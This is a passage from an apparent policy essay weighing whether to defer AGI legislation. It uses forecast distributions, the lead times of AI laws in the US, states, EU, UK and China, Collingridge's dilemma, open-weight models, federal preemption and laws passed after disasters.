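A legislature deciding whether to defer AGI laws needs to know how likely a dangerous system is to arrive before those laws could take effect. People who defend deferral by saying that AGI is decades away are usually citing a median forecast, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Two forecasts with the same median can give very different chances of a much earlier arrival.

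The two forecasts below are invented, and both have a median at the start of 2040. In each, the logarithm of the wait from January 2027 is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the narrow forecast and 1.2 in the wide one. In this example, a bill introduced now would bind developers from the start of 2030, and the same bill postponed for four years would do so from the start of 2034.

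| Chance of arrival before the start of | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | below 0.1% | 11% |
| 2034 | 2% | 30% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | above 99% | 78% |

If F(t) is the chance that a dangerous system has arrived by date t:

chance that the delay matters = F(late rule binds) − F(early rule binds)

This is 2 percentage points under the narrow forecast, which makes waiting look fairly safe, but 19 points under the wide one. The wide forecast also includes a 22 percent chance that nothing dangerous will have arrived by 2060, so someone can think the worry may be misplaced and still have good reason not to wait.

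The real forecasts look more like the wide one. A similar curve through the Forecasting Research Institute's 25 and 50 percent points, adjusted for the 20 percent chance of no AGI before 2100, gives a 1 or 2 percent chance of AGI by the start of 2030 and about 9 percent by the start of 2034. This calculation is crude, and the panel didn't give those figures. But it means that even under the most distant of these forecasts, there is about a 7 percent chance that AGI would arrive during a four-year delay between those dates.

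A panel's median also hides disagreement among its members. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the institute's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. Suppose five experts put the chance of AGI by 2034 at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 percent. The median is 5 percent, but the average is nearly 18. A legislator who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the average.

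The single most likely year is also a poor guide to how much time remains. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the scenario kept 2027 as its date because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, although his median had moved to 2028 and some of his co-authors' medians were in the early 2030s. Readers who took 2027 as the group's prediction, or dismissed the scenario because they thought 2027 unlikely, misunderstood it.

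The two-period test also depends on how likely the system would be to do great damage once it arrived, and how much of that damage an early rule would prevent. If there is a 7 percent chance that the delay matters, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe given arrival, and a rule that would prevent a fifth of such catastrophes, waiting adds about 0.14 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. For a risk to everyone alive, that would justify considerable expense, but the result depends heavily on the last two numbers, for which the evidence is much weaker than for the first.

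Very early dates can weaken the case for an ordinary law. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a bill that binds developers in 2030 will be too late, as will one that binds them in 2034. Congress would then need something much faster, or a way to slow the technology while it wrote the law. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt frontier AI development, told AP that a pause would give lawmakers that time. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below half. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case there is.

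## Which AI laws came first, and how long they took

The example above assumed that a bill introduced now would take three years to bind developers. Real AI laws have taken from four months to almost seven years. The order in which governments passed them also matters to the argument for postponement. Some governments began with present harms, while California passed laws on both present and future harms in a single year. The European Union can now enforce its rules for advanced models, but has postponed many of its rules on present harms.

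### Congress

Congress has passed no binding rules on AGI risk, so its record is a rough test of what deferral achieves. In May 2024 four senators led by Chuck Schumer published the road map described earlier. They left committees to draft bills and asked for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research. In December 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats published a report with 89 recommendations. The task force favoured small changes to existing law as problems appeared.

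Neither document was legally binding. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted safety rules, complained that two years of work had ended in advice to rely on existing laws and keep monitoring AI. It concluded that every attempt at AI legislation in that Congress had failed, including bills on urgent harms. The Senate passed a first version of the Take It Down Act in December 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before the Congress ended.

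The sponsors reintroduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 16 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes*. The Senate passed the bill in February without objection, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, according to the National Association of Counties' notice *TAKE IT DOWN Act signed into law*. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

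The two parts of the law took effect a year apart. The criminal ban applied immediately, with up to two years in prison for publishing an image of an adult and up to three for one of a minor. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to prepare for the other part, which requires them to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's written notice identifying it and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC (2026), the federal consumer-protection agency, has opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply. In a letter, it warned "nudify" services, which make fake nude images, of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

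Even this short law may have a gap, because the criminal part covers both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the part on removal mentions only the first. A court could conclude that platforms don't have to remove deepfakes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), although the Act's definitions also support the opposite reading. Congress acted after most states already had laws against sharing intimate images without consent.

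Bills on children's safety have done worse, despite wide support. In February 2022, members of Congress first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which covers online platforms generally. The Senate passed a children's online safety package in 2024, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2025), but it didn't become law. In June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117, according to Brooks Pierce's *Federal Online Child-Safety Legislation Gains Momentum* (2026).

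The House package combines more than a dozen earlier bills, including one on chatbots. According to a March summary from Representative Guthrie's office (2026), when a provider knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI and provide details of a suicide hotline, and could not claim to be a licensed professional.

The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act includes a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care to design their features to avoid certain harms to minors. The House replaced this with a duty to have reasonable policies and procedures. The two main Senate sponsors refused to support a bill without the duty of care. Senator Rand Paul objected to the duty because he thought platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability, and on 30 September he blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a vote. These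 bills will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, cleared a Senate committee 22 to 0, as Medill reported, but hasn't become law. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them, passed the Senate in January 2026 and was still pending in the House when *Reason* published *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*.

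The main child-safety bill stalled over disputes about free speech and how strict the duty should be. There is no sign that a bill on AGI risk took its place. Bills on later risks ran into the same obstacles. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* (The Straits Times) reports that the House had four working days left before the election campaign and that both parties were divided internally.

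*Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes two senators who gave simpler explanations. Rick Scott listed election security and a budget among Congress's unfinished work and asked whether anyone expected it to "get AI done". Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If Warner is right, Congress will act on AGI risk only after an accident, even if it regulates deepfakes sooner.

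The Senate has probably spent more time on electricity than on AGI. In late September, the only AI measure that Congress seemed likely to pass before the election concerned consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect consumers from the cost of powering data centres, as Crowell & Moring reported. Leaders of both parties in the House also wanted the annual defence bill to include limits on chip exports, according to Lau and colleagues.

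### The states

State legislatures passed far more AI laws than Congress. They had enacted one by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). By the time of the study, 31 states had set up committees to examine AI, and 18 had published reports that generally emphasised benefits over risks. The study cites research finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws. The committees may have helped, or states that already wanted to regulate may have been more likely to create them.

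Colorado began with an urgent harm, discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators introduced the bill in April 2024 and the governor signed it in May, faster than any of the other American laws passed, but he asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They moved the start of enforcement from February 2026 to June 2026 and then to January 2027, which makes the law among the slowest to take effect. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* also gives January 2027 for California's rules on automated decisions.

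California passed laws on both kinds of harm at almost the same time. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, on frontier AI, in January 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it in September. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, on companion chatbots, which Senator Steve Padilla had also introduced in January. Both took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, while all developers of covered models must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least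 every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

SB 53 passed quickly partly because an earlier bill had failed. Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it. Counted from its introduction, California's frontier rules took 23 months instead of 12. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirements that developers hire outside auditors and be able to shut down their models. Wiener added most of SB 53's transparency rules only in July 2025, after the governor's experts had reported.

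New York also started with chatbots. Its 2025 budget required AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and that rule took effect in November. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, in March 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since taken up frontier models in SB 315.

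California kept passing laws on present harms after it enacted a frontier AI law. Lau and colleagues report that Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety in September 2026. One requires companion chatbot operators to have parental controls and undergo outside audits. Newsom also signed two bills that set up state systems for approving independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, which could help address both present harms and frontier AI risks.

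Other states are moving in the same direction. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose thinks many of them copy ineffective social media rules, such as age checks and outright bans.

### The European Union's reverse order

The EU now enforces its rules for advanced models ahead of many of its rules on present harms, though nobody planned this order. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, dealt mainly with particular uses of AI. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. National governments added some in December 2022, and the European Parliament proposed stricter ones in June 2023.

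These additions nearly prevented a deal. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and suggested codes of conduct instead. Negotiators compromised in December, and the Act became law in June 2024. The dispute delayed the Act by only weeks, but it is the best European evidence that a dispute about advanced AI can endanger rules on present harms, because the same bill covered both.

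Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for "systemic" risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

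The rules on high-risk systems address more familiar harms. They cover AI that helps decide who gets hired, promoted or dismissed, who can borrow money and who gets a place at a school. Companies must control the quality of their data, keep records and arrange for people to supervise the system. These duties were also due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed to know how to comply.

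The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. These delayed the duties for employment and similar uses until 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. The Commission can now fine a developer for neglecting catastrophic risks, but an applicant rejected by biased hiring software must still rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws.

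The rules for general-purpose models probably didn't cause the delay. They apply to a small number of developers, and one office in Brussels enforces them. The high-risk rules apply to a very large number of employers, banks, schools and manufacturers, and mostly rely on authorities in 27 countries. A law on a present harm can therefore be harder to put into practice than a law on a future one. The same amendments also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2026, so the EU acted on one urgent harm while postponing rules on others.

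### Britain and China

Britain comes closest to deliberately postponing a law on the most powerful AI models. The government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on their developers, but it has not introduced a bill. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation, which it can't compel.

Parliament has meanwhile legislated on present harms. The Online Safety Act of 2023 made it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including fake ones. It also requires platforms to deal with illegal content, which the regulator could enforce from March 2025. In 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if nobody shares it. Britain has therefore gained more of the expected benefits of deferral than the United States has. But Parliament passed the Online Safety Act before the government promised a frontier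 bill, so the absence of that bill can't explain this success.

China also began by regulating particular uses of AI, and its regulators moved much faster. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar content, followed in January 2023. They require companies to label such content and to tell users to get people's consent before altering their faces or voices. Regulators proposed rules for public generative AI services in April 2023 and put them into force that August.

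Chinese agencies can issue such rules without a vote in the legislature or much fear of a court challenge. They also use these rules to control political speech. American legislators can learn little from this speed unless they want to give an agency similar powers.

### The lead times

The table shows how many calendar months passed from the first formal proposal until an authority could enforce the main duties. For the Chinese rules, the proposal is the public draft.

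| Law | Main subject | Proposed | Enacted | Enforceable | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI services | Urgent harms | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| China, deep synthesis | Urgent harms | January 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 | 12 months |
| California, SB 243 | Urgent harms | January 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| US, Take It Down Act, platform duties | Urgent harms | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 23 months |
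| Colorado, automated decisions | Urgent harms | April 2024 | May 2024 | January 2027 | 33 months |
| UK, Online Safety Act, illegal content | Urgent harms | March 2022 | October 2023 | March 2025 | 36 months |
| EU, high-risk systems, including employment | Urgent harms | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 80 months |
| California, SB 53 | AGI risk | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
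| New York, RAISE Act | AGI risk | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU, general-purpose models | Partly AGI risk | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | 64 months |

The seven laws on urgent harms took a median of 23 months and the three on advanced models took 22, although three laws are too few for a meaningful average. The time depended more on the government than on the subject. Both of California's laws took 12 months, while both sets of EU rules took more than five years.

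Enacting a law often takes less time than making it enforceable. Colorado enacted its law in one month and will have taken another 32 to make it enforceable. The EU took 38 months to enact its rules for general-purpose models, and another 26 passed before the Commission could impose fines. But that total of 64 months includes time before anyone had drafted rules for such models. Counted from December 2022, when national governments added them, the total is 44 months.

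These figures make legislation look faster than it is because the table excludes bills that never became law. Versions of the Kids Online Safety Act have been before Congress for 58 months without passing. SB 1047, which was never enacted, has no lead time. The average lead time of enacted laws can't be used to estimate a bill's chance of becoming law.

### Counting back from an AGI date

If a law must be enforceable before AGI arrives, legislators can find the latest month to propose it by subtracting its lead time from a forecast date for AGI. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds of AGI by the first date below, the end of 2027. The last date, the start of 2050, is close to the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, assuming AGI comes before 2100. For the middle date, the start of 2034, the rough calculation from the same experts' answers gave about a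 9 percent chance of AGI by then.

| Lead time | AGI in December 2027 | AGI in January 2034 | AGI in January 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, as for SB 53 | December 2026 | January 2033 | January 2049 |
| 22 months, as for the RAISE Act | February 2026 | March 2032 | March 2048 |
| 44 months, EU rules from December 2022 | April 2024 | May 2030 | May 2046 |
| 64 months, EU rules from April 2021 | August 2022 | September 2028 | September 2044 |

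With the early date, even a legislature as fast as California's would have to propose a law this month, and the EU would have had to begin before ChatGPT was released. With the late date, nobody needs to start before the 2040s. The middle column is for a legislator who wants protection against a one-in-ten chance. On that date, an EU-style law has to begin in 2028, and a California-style law can wait until 2033.

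Congress has never passed a law on frontier AI, so there is no record of how long one would take. If a member introduced a bill in January 2027 and it moved as fast as the Take It Down Act, it would start to bind developers in December 2028. That estimate is optimistic because the Take It Down Act faced little opposition, with only two House members voting against it.

The laws with short lead times are also light ones. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, which they can prepare for in a few months. A licensing system would need an agency, technical standards and trained staff, and the EU's experience with standards suggests that putting these in place could take years after the vote. Anyone who expects to need a strict law would therefore have to start earlier than SB 53's 12 months suggest.

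### Whether deferral delivered

Deferral is supposed to let legislatures deal with urgent harms sooner. In the four years since ChatGPT's release, Congress has passed no binding rules for frontier developers and one major law on AI's present harms. If deferral saved any time, Congress didn't spend it on deepfakes and chatbots. A supporter of deferral could fairly answer that Congress never really tried it, since members still held hearings on extreme risks and argued over kill switches. But if Congress had deferred more strictly, members would still have disagreed about the duty of care.

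Britain and China passed laws on urgent AI harms while postponing laws on later risks, so the strategy can work. But neither case shows that postponing frontier rules is why those laws passed. Colorado has twice postponed its rules on automated decisions, even though it had no frontier law competing for legislators' attention.

There is also little evidence that frontier laws prevent laws on present harms. California and New York each passed a chatbot law and a frontier law in the same year, and California then passed 13 more laws on children's safety. The EU's case is less clear, because its dispute over general-purpose models could have stopped the whole AI Act from passing. But late standards explain the postponement after the Act passed better than competition between the two sets of rules does.

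California shows that a legislature can pass both a frontier law and a law on present harms. It can't establish how likely the first is to crowd out the second, a probability the earlier test called q. If we count California, New York and the EU as three cases in which a frontier law didn't prevent a law on present harms, the chance of seeing three such cases in a row would be 0.8³, or 51 percent, with a q of 20 percent, and 12.5 percent with a q of 50 percent. It would take 11 independent cases without crowding out to make a q of 25 percent or more implausible by the usual 5 percent standard. New York's law borrowed heavily from California's, so even these three cases aren't fully independent.

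Crowding out was also less likely in these cases than it would be in Congress. Democrats control California's legislature, which has no filibuster, and they passed a frontier law only after dropping the duties that companies had fought hardest. A strict federal bill would need votes from both parties, so it could take much more of the Senate's time than SB 53 took of the California legislature's.

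## What becomes harder when rules come later

Even if Congress eventually found time to pass a strict law, that law might do less good than it would now. The argument for postponement depends on the assumption that a late rule will still work, which scholars of technology were questioning decades before anyone proposed an AI law.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty of controlling a technology in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them and still be able to change the technology. Early on, they don't know enough about the harm to justify controls. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harm is obvious, control "has become costly and slow".

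His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By 1980 everyone could see the pollution, but so many other things depended on cars that changing cars meant changing much else.

Supporters of deferral can cite the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, and opponents the second. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply, rather than waiting or trying harder to predict. That meant keeping several options open and being wary of technologies with long lead times, huge units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. The data centres used to train frontier models have most of these features, although the software they run is much easier to replace.

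Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge had said that such predictions were impossible early on. Croy thought that people usually have at least partial knowledge. Forecasting the effects of electric cars in 1990, for example, was much easier than forecasting those of the first cars.

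*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, recommends considering what people know about a risk separately from their ability to control it. Congress can learn more about job loss and still pay benefits later, but an accident that taught people about AGI risk could also leave them less able to control it.

### When firms and users depend on AI

A tax on automation has much less influence on a firm that has already reorganised its work around AI. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an accountant costs a firm $60,000 a year. Software that could replace her costs $50,000 a year, plus $32,000 for setup, or $8,000 a year over four years. Before the firm pays for setup, a tax of more than $2,000 a year on the software would make it cheaper to keep the accountant. Once the setup money is spent, the tax would have to exceed $10,000 a year to make going back to an accountant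 cheaper.

| Yearly cost | Accountant | Software, before the firm switches | Software, after the firm switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $60,000 | $58,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 percent tax on the software | $60,000 | $63,000 | $55,000 |

Without a tax, the firm replaces the accountant with software. If the tax is already in force, she is cheaper than the software and keeps her job. If the tax arrives after the switch, the firm keeps the software because it has already paid for the setup. Any tax above 4 percent would have prevented the switch, but only a tax above 20 percent would reverse it, even if hiring and training a new accountant cost nothing.

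*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) argues that robots running on general AI models would make late action even harder. Earlier industrial machines were fixed in one place, whereas a company can reuse the same model in many industries. These robots would also take over tasks within jobs, which is less visible than the loss of whole jobs. Governments could then be slow to notice the disruption, respond to it and help the people affected, and each delay would make the others worse. The paper presents this timing as possible, not universal.

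Dependence on AI matters to AGI risk mainly if a regulator needs to withdraw a model. If hospitals and banks used a model every day and a regulator found a dangerous flaw in it, switching it off could hurt people too. But AI companies replace their best models far more often than drivers replace their cars, so a rule that covered only new models would soon apply to most of what people use. Dependence does little to hinder a duty to test models or report incidents, because nobody has to stop using a model.

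Governments can also stop using systems they have come to rely on. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights, and the government stopped using it. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) give this example in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, although they warn that AI becomes hard to change once institutions build it into their work.

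### Whether the industry becomes harder to regulate

Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on opposing rules. By September 2026 the industry was spending millions of dollars on lobbyists, advertisements and events in Washington, and its political groups were spending tens of millions on elections, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. But those groups mostly backed candidates in one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out. The companies also disagree with one another, and Anthropic often supports stricter rules than its competitors do.

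The industry has also lost some important disputes. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reports.

Opposition to a law on AI job loss could grow more than opposition to a law on frontier models. Only a few companies build frontier models, but every employer that replaces staff with software would have a reason to oppose a tax on it. Support for a job-loss law could also grow, because people who lose their jobs can vote.

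For AGI risk, control over expertise may matter more than campaign money. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "Kehoe" problem, after a scientist who dominated research on lead in the 1930s. Companies that made or used leaded petrol paid for much of his work, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers, so if Congress waits without training its own specialists, it may have to rely on these companies for advice on regulating them.

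### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them, and no later law can retrieve every copy. The same is true if someone steals the weights and distributes them.

Capabilities also spread when other companies build similar models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures are too old to describe the current gap, but they show how quickly a lead can shrink.

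In a hypothetical case, a company's private model becomes able to guide someone through making a biological weapon in January 2028. A year later, a model that anyone can download has the same ability. If a legislature took as long to respond to the first model as California took to pass SB 53 and bring it into force, its rules would take effect just as the second model came out. If it took 23 months, as Congress did with the Take It Down Act, the rules would come 11 months too late to stop the second model's release.

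A late law could still cover newer models, and governments could make misuse harder in other ways, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Running the largest models also requires expensive chips, which are easier to track than files. But rules on publishing and protecting model weights have to be in place before a dangerous model exists, so waiting for proof of harm defeats their purpose.

The spread of downloadable models is a smaller problem for laws on jobs, because an employer can't hide the loss of its entire workforce by using one. But an employer could avoid a tax on AI subscriptions by using a free model.

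### Competition for investment

Governments may weaken their rules, or decline to pass any, to attract AI companies. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it holds only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow companies down considerably, and racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

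He rejects all three assumptions, but his case against the second is doubtful. He argues that investment flows towards regulated markets, yet the United States has attracted most of the world's private AI investment while having few binding federal rules.

It is also unclear whether this competition gets worse with time. California is home to most of the leading American developers and passed a frontier AI law anyway. Moving may not help a company avoid state rules. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over its law on automated decisions, complaining that the law would apply to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Voters' support for limits on data centres also suggests that local governments may become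 less eager for AI investment.

A tax on automation is vulnerable to competition between jurisdictions, because a firm can have its bookkeeping done in a state or country without one. This is true whenever the tax begins, and delay makes it worse only if other places use the time to attract the work.

### The social media precedent

People who oppose waiting often point to social media. The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Should Not Repeat Social Media Mistakes in an AI World* (2024) argues that Congress failed to act in time and was still holding hearings years later about damage already done.

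Congress passed some internet laws early but postponed a general privacy law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and a 1998 law restricted the collection of data about children under 13. The FTC asked for a general privacy law in 2000, but its new chairman said the following year that better enforcement should come first.

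Facebook launched in 2004. In 2018, when it had more than two billion users, the public learned that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained data on tens of millions of them. The FTC fined the company $5 billion the next year, but Congress still passed no general privacy law.

California passed its own privacy law in 2018, and other states followed. In 2022 a House committee approved a federal privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected because the bill would have overridden much of California's law, and the full House never voted on it. Congress had waited so long that the states' laws became an obstacle to a federal one, and the same could easily happen with AI.

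Section 230 is a less useful precedent in other respects. It was an early law that protected an industry, so we can learn little from it about what happens when Congress does nothing. It more closely resembles preemption of state laws. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell called the proposed ban on state AI laws "Section 230 on steroids". Another difference is that a business can often replace one AI model with another, whereas people find it hard to leave a social network while their friends are still on it.

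Europe's experience suggests that a late law can still change how very large companies behave. The EU adopted data protection rules in 1995 and replaced them with much stricter ones that took effect in 2018, when Facebook was already enormous. The stricter law was easier to introduce because regulators and a basic set of rights already existed.

Social media's effects on children and privacy resemble the harms from chatbots much more than job displacement or loss of control. The social media precedent therefore mainly supports regulating chatbots soon, which most people who want to postpone other AI laws already favour.

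### When Congress also stops the states

If Congress waits but lets states regulate, California and New York can reduce some of the damage in the meantime, and Congress can use their incident reports to decide what to regulate. In the two-period test, state laws lower D, the damage during the wait, and raise r, the chance of learning something useful. Banning state laws without passing federal rules removes both benefits, so anyone who wants to wait for better evidence has a reason to oppose such a ban.

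In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a joint letter mostly by state legislators, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues pointed out that the ban would have blocked twenty states' laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. It would therefore have postponed rules on urgent harms too.

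In the Senate, supporters turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money, and people disagreed about how much was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states with AI rules would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Cantwell said the wording threatened $42 billion in broadband grants, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

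Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the ban, then agreed with Ted Cruz, its main Senate supporter, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed during a long session of amendment votes (Inside Privacy, *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

The margin overstates senators' support for state regulation, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once the deal had failed. But the ban did draw opposition from both parties, including from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were promoting similar language again by November.

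President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on indirect pressure. Besides the lawsuits and broadband conditions described earlier, it directs other agencies to consider withholding grants from states that won't agree to suspend AI laws conflicting with his policy (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

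The order directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. It allowed for other exemptions but did not name frontier safety or jobs. Under such a law, states could keep acting on child safety, an urgent harm, but their laws on frontier safety and jobs could be overridden.

The pressure may already have had some effect in Colorado. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit two weeks after it began. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. But Polis had wanted changes since 2024, so the lawsuit may have made little difference.

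The industry argues that a company operating nationwide shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told the December panel that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, as Keith reported. He expects such conflicts to be especially expensive for small businesses and to lead some of them to withdraw from certain states.

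CCIA estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than nine tenths of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group assumes preemption would cause. The estimate is therefore weak evidence, though the conflicts between state laws are real. Some legal scholars also object that one state's view of acceptable risk may not represent the country's. That objection is fair in California's case, since people in other states can't vote for its legislators.

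Gonzalez and colleagues reply that the alternative to state laws was almost no law, not a coherent national one. They have been right so far on frontier safety. They also say the ban probably conflicted with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states. This argument is less convincing because Congress has wide authority to override state laws that affect interstate commerce.

Salib (2025), who is sceptical of most AI regulation, makes a more careful case for state laws in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. He argues that the first state law on catastrophic risk couldn't create a patchwork by itself, and that other states would find it easier to copy a good law than to write an incompatible one. New York later brought its RAISE Act closer to California's law, much as he expected.

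Salib also pointed out that Congress could still override state laws if they became a serious problem. Waiting therefore has option value for preemption too, because Congress could first see whether the patchwork of state laws did much harm. But the 2022 privacy bill suggests that states with established laws will fight to keep them, so preemption may also become harder with time.

### Laws passed after disasters

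Disasters can make legislators willing to pass stricter laws. The sedative thalidomide caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. After American newspapers publicised the danger in July 1962, Congress responded with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required rigorous trials of new drugs. President Kennedy signed them that October.

Congress could act so quickly because Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill. The Food and Drug Administration had kept thalidomide off the American market using its powers under a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people. That weaker law protected Americans until Congress passed the stronger one, which an experienced agency could then enforce. The thalidomide case is therefore better evidence for passing a modest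 law early than for having no law until a disaster.

Air travel became safer over a much longer period. Eguiluz and colleagues report that an American or Canadian passenger had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure in 1959, compared with about 1 in 29 million in recent years in the United States or the EU. They credit regulation, although better engines and navigation surely helped too. Investigators could study each crash and recommend changes while other planes kept flying.

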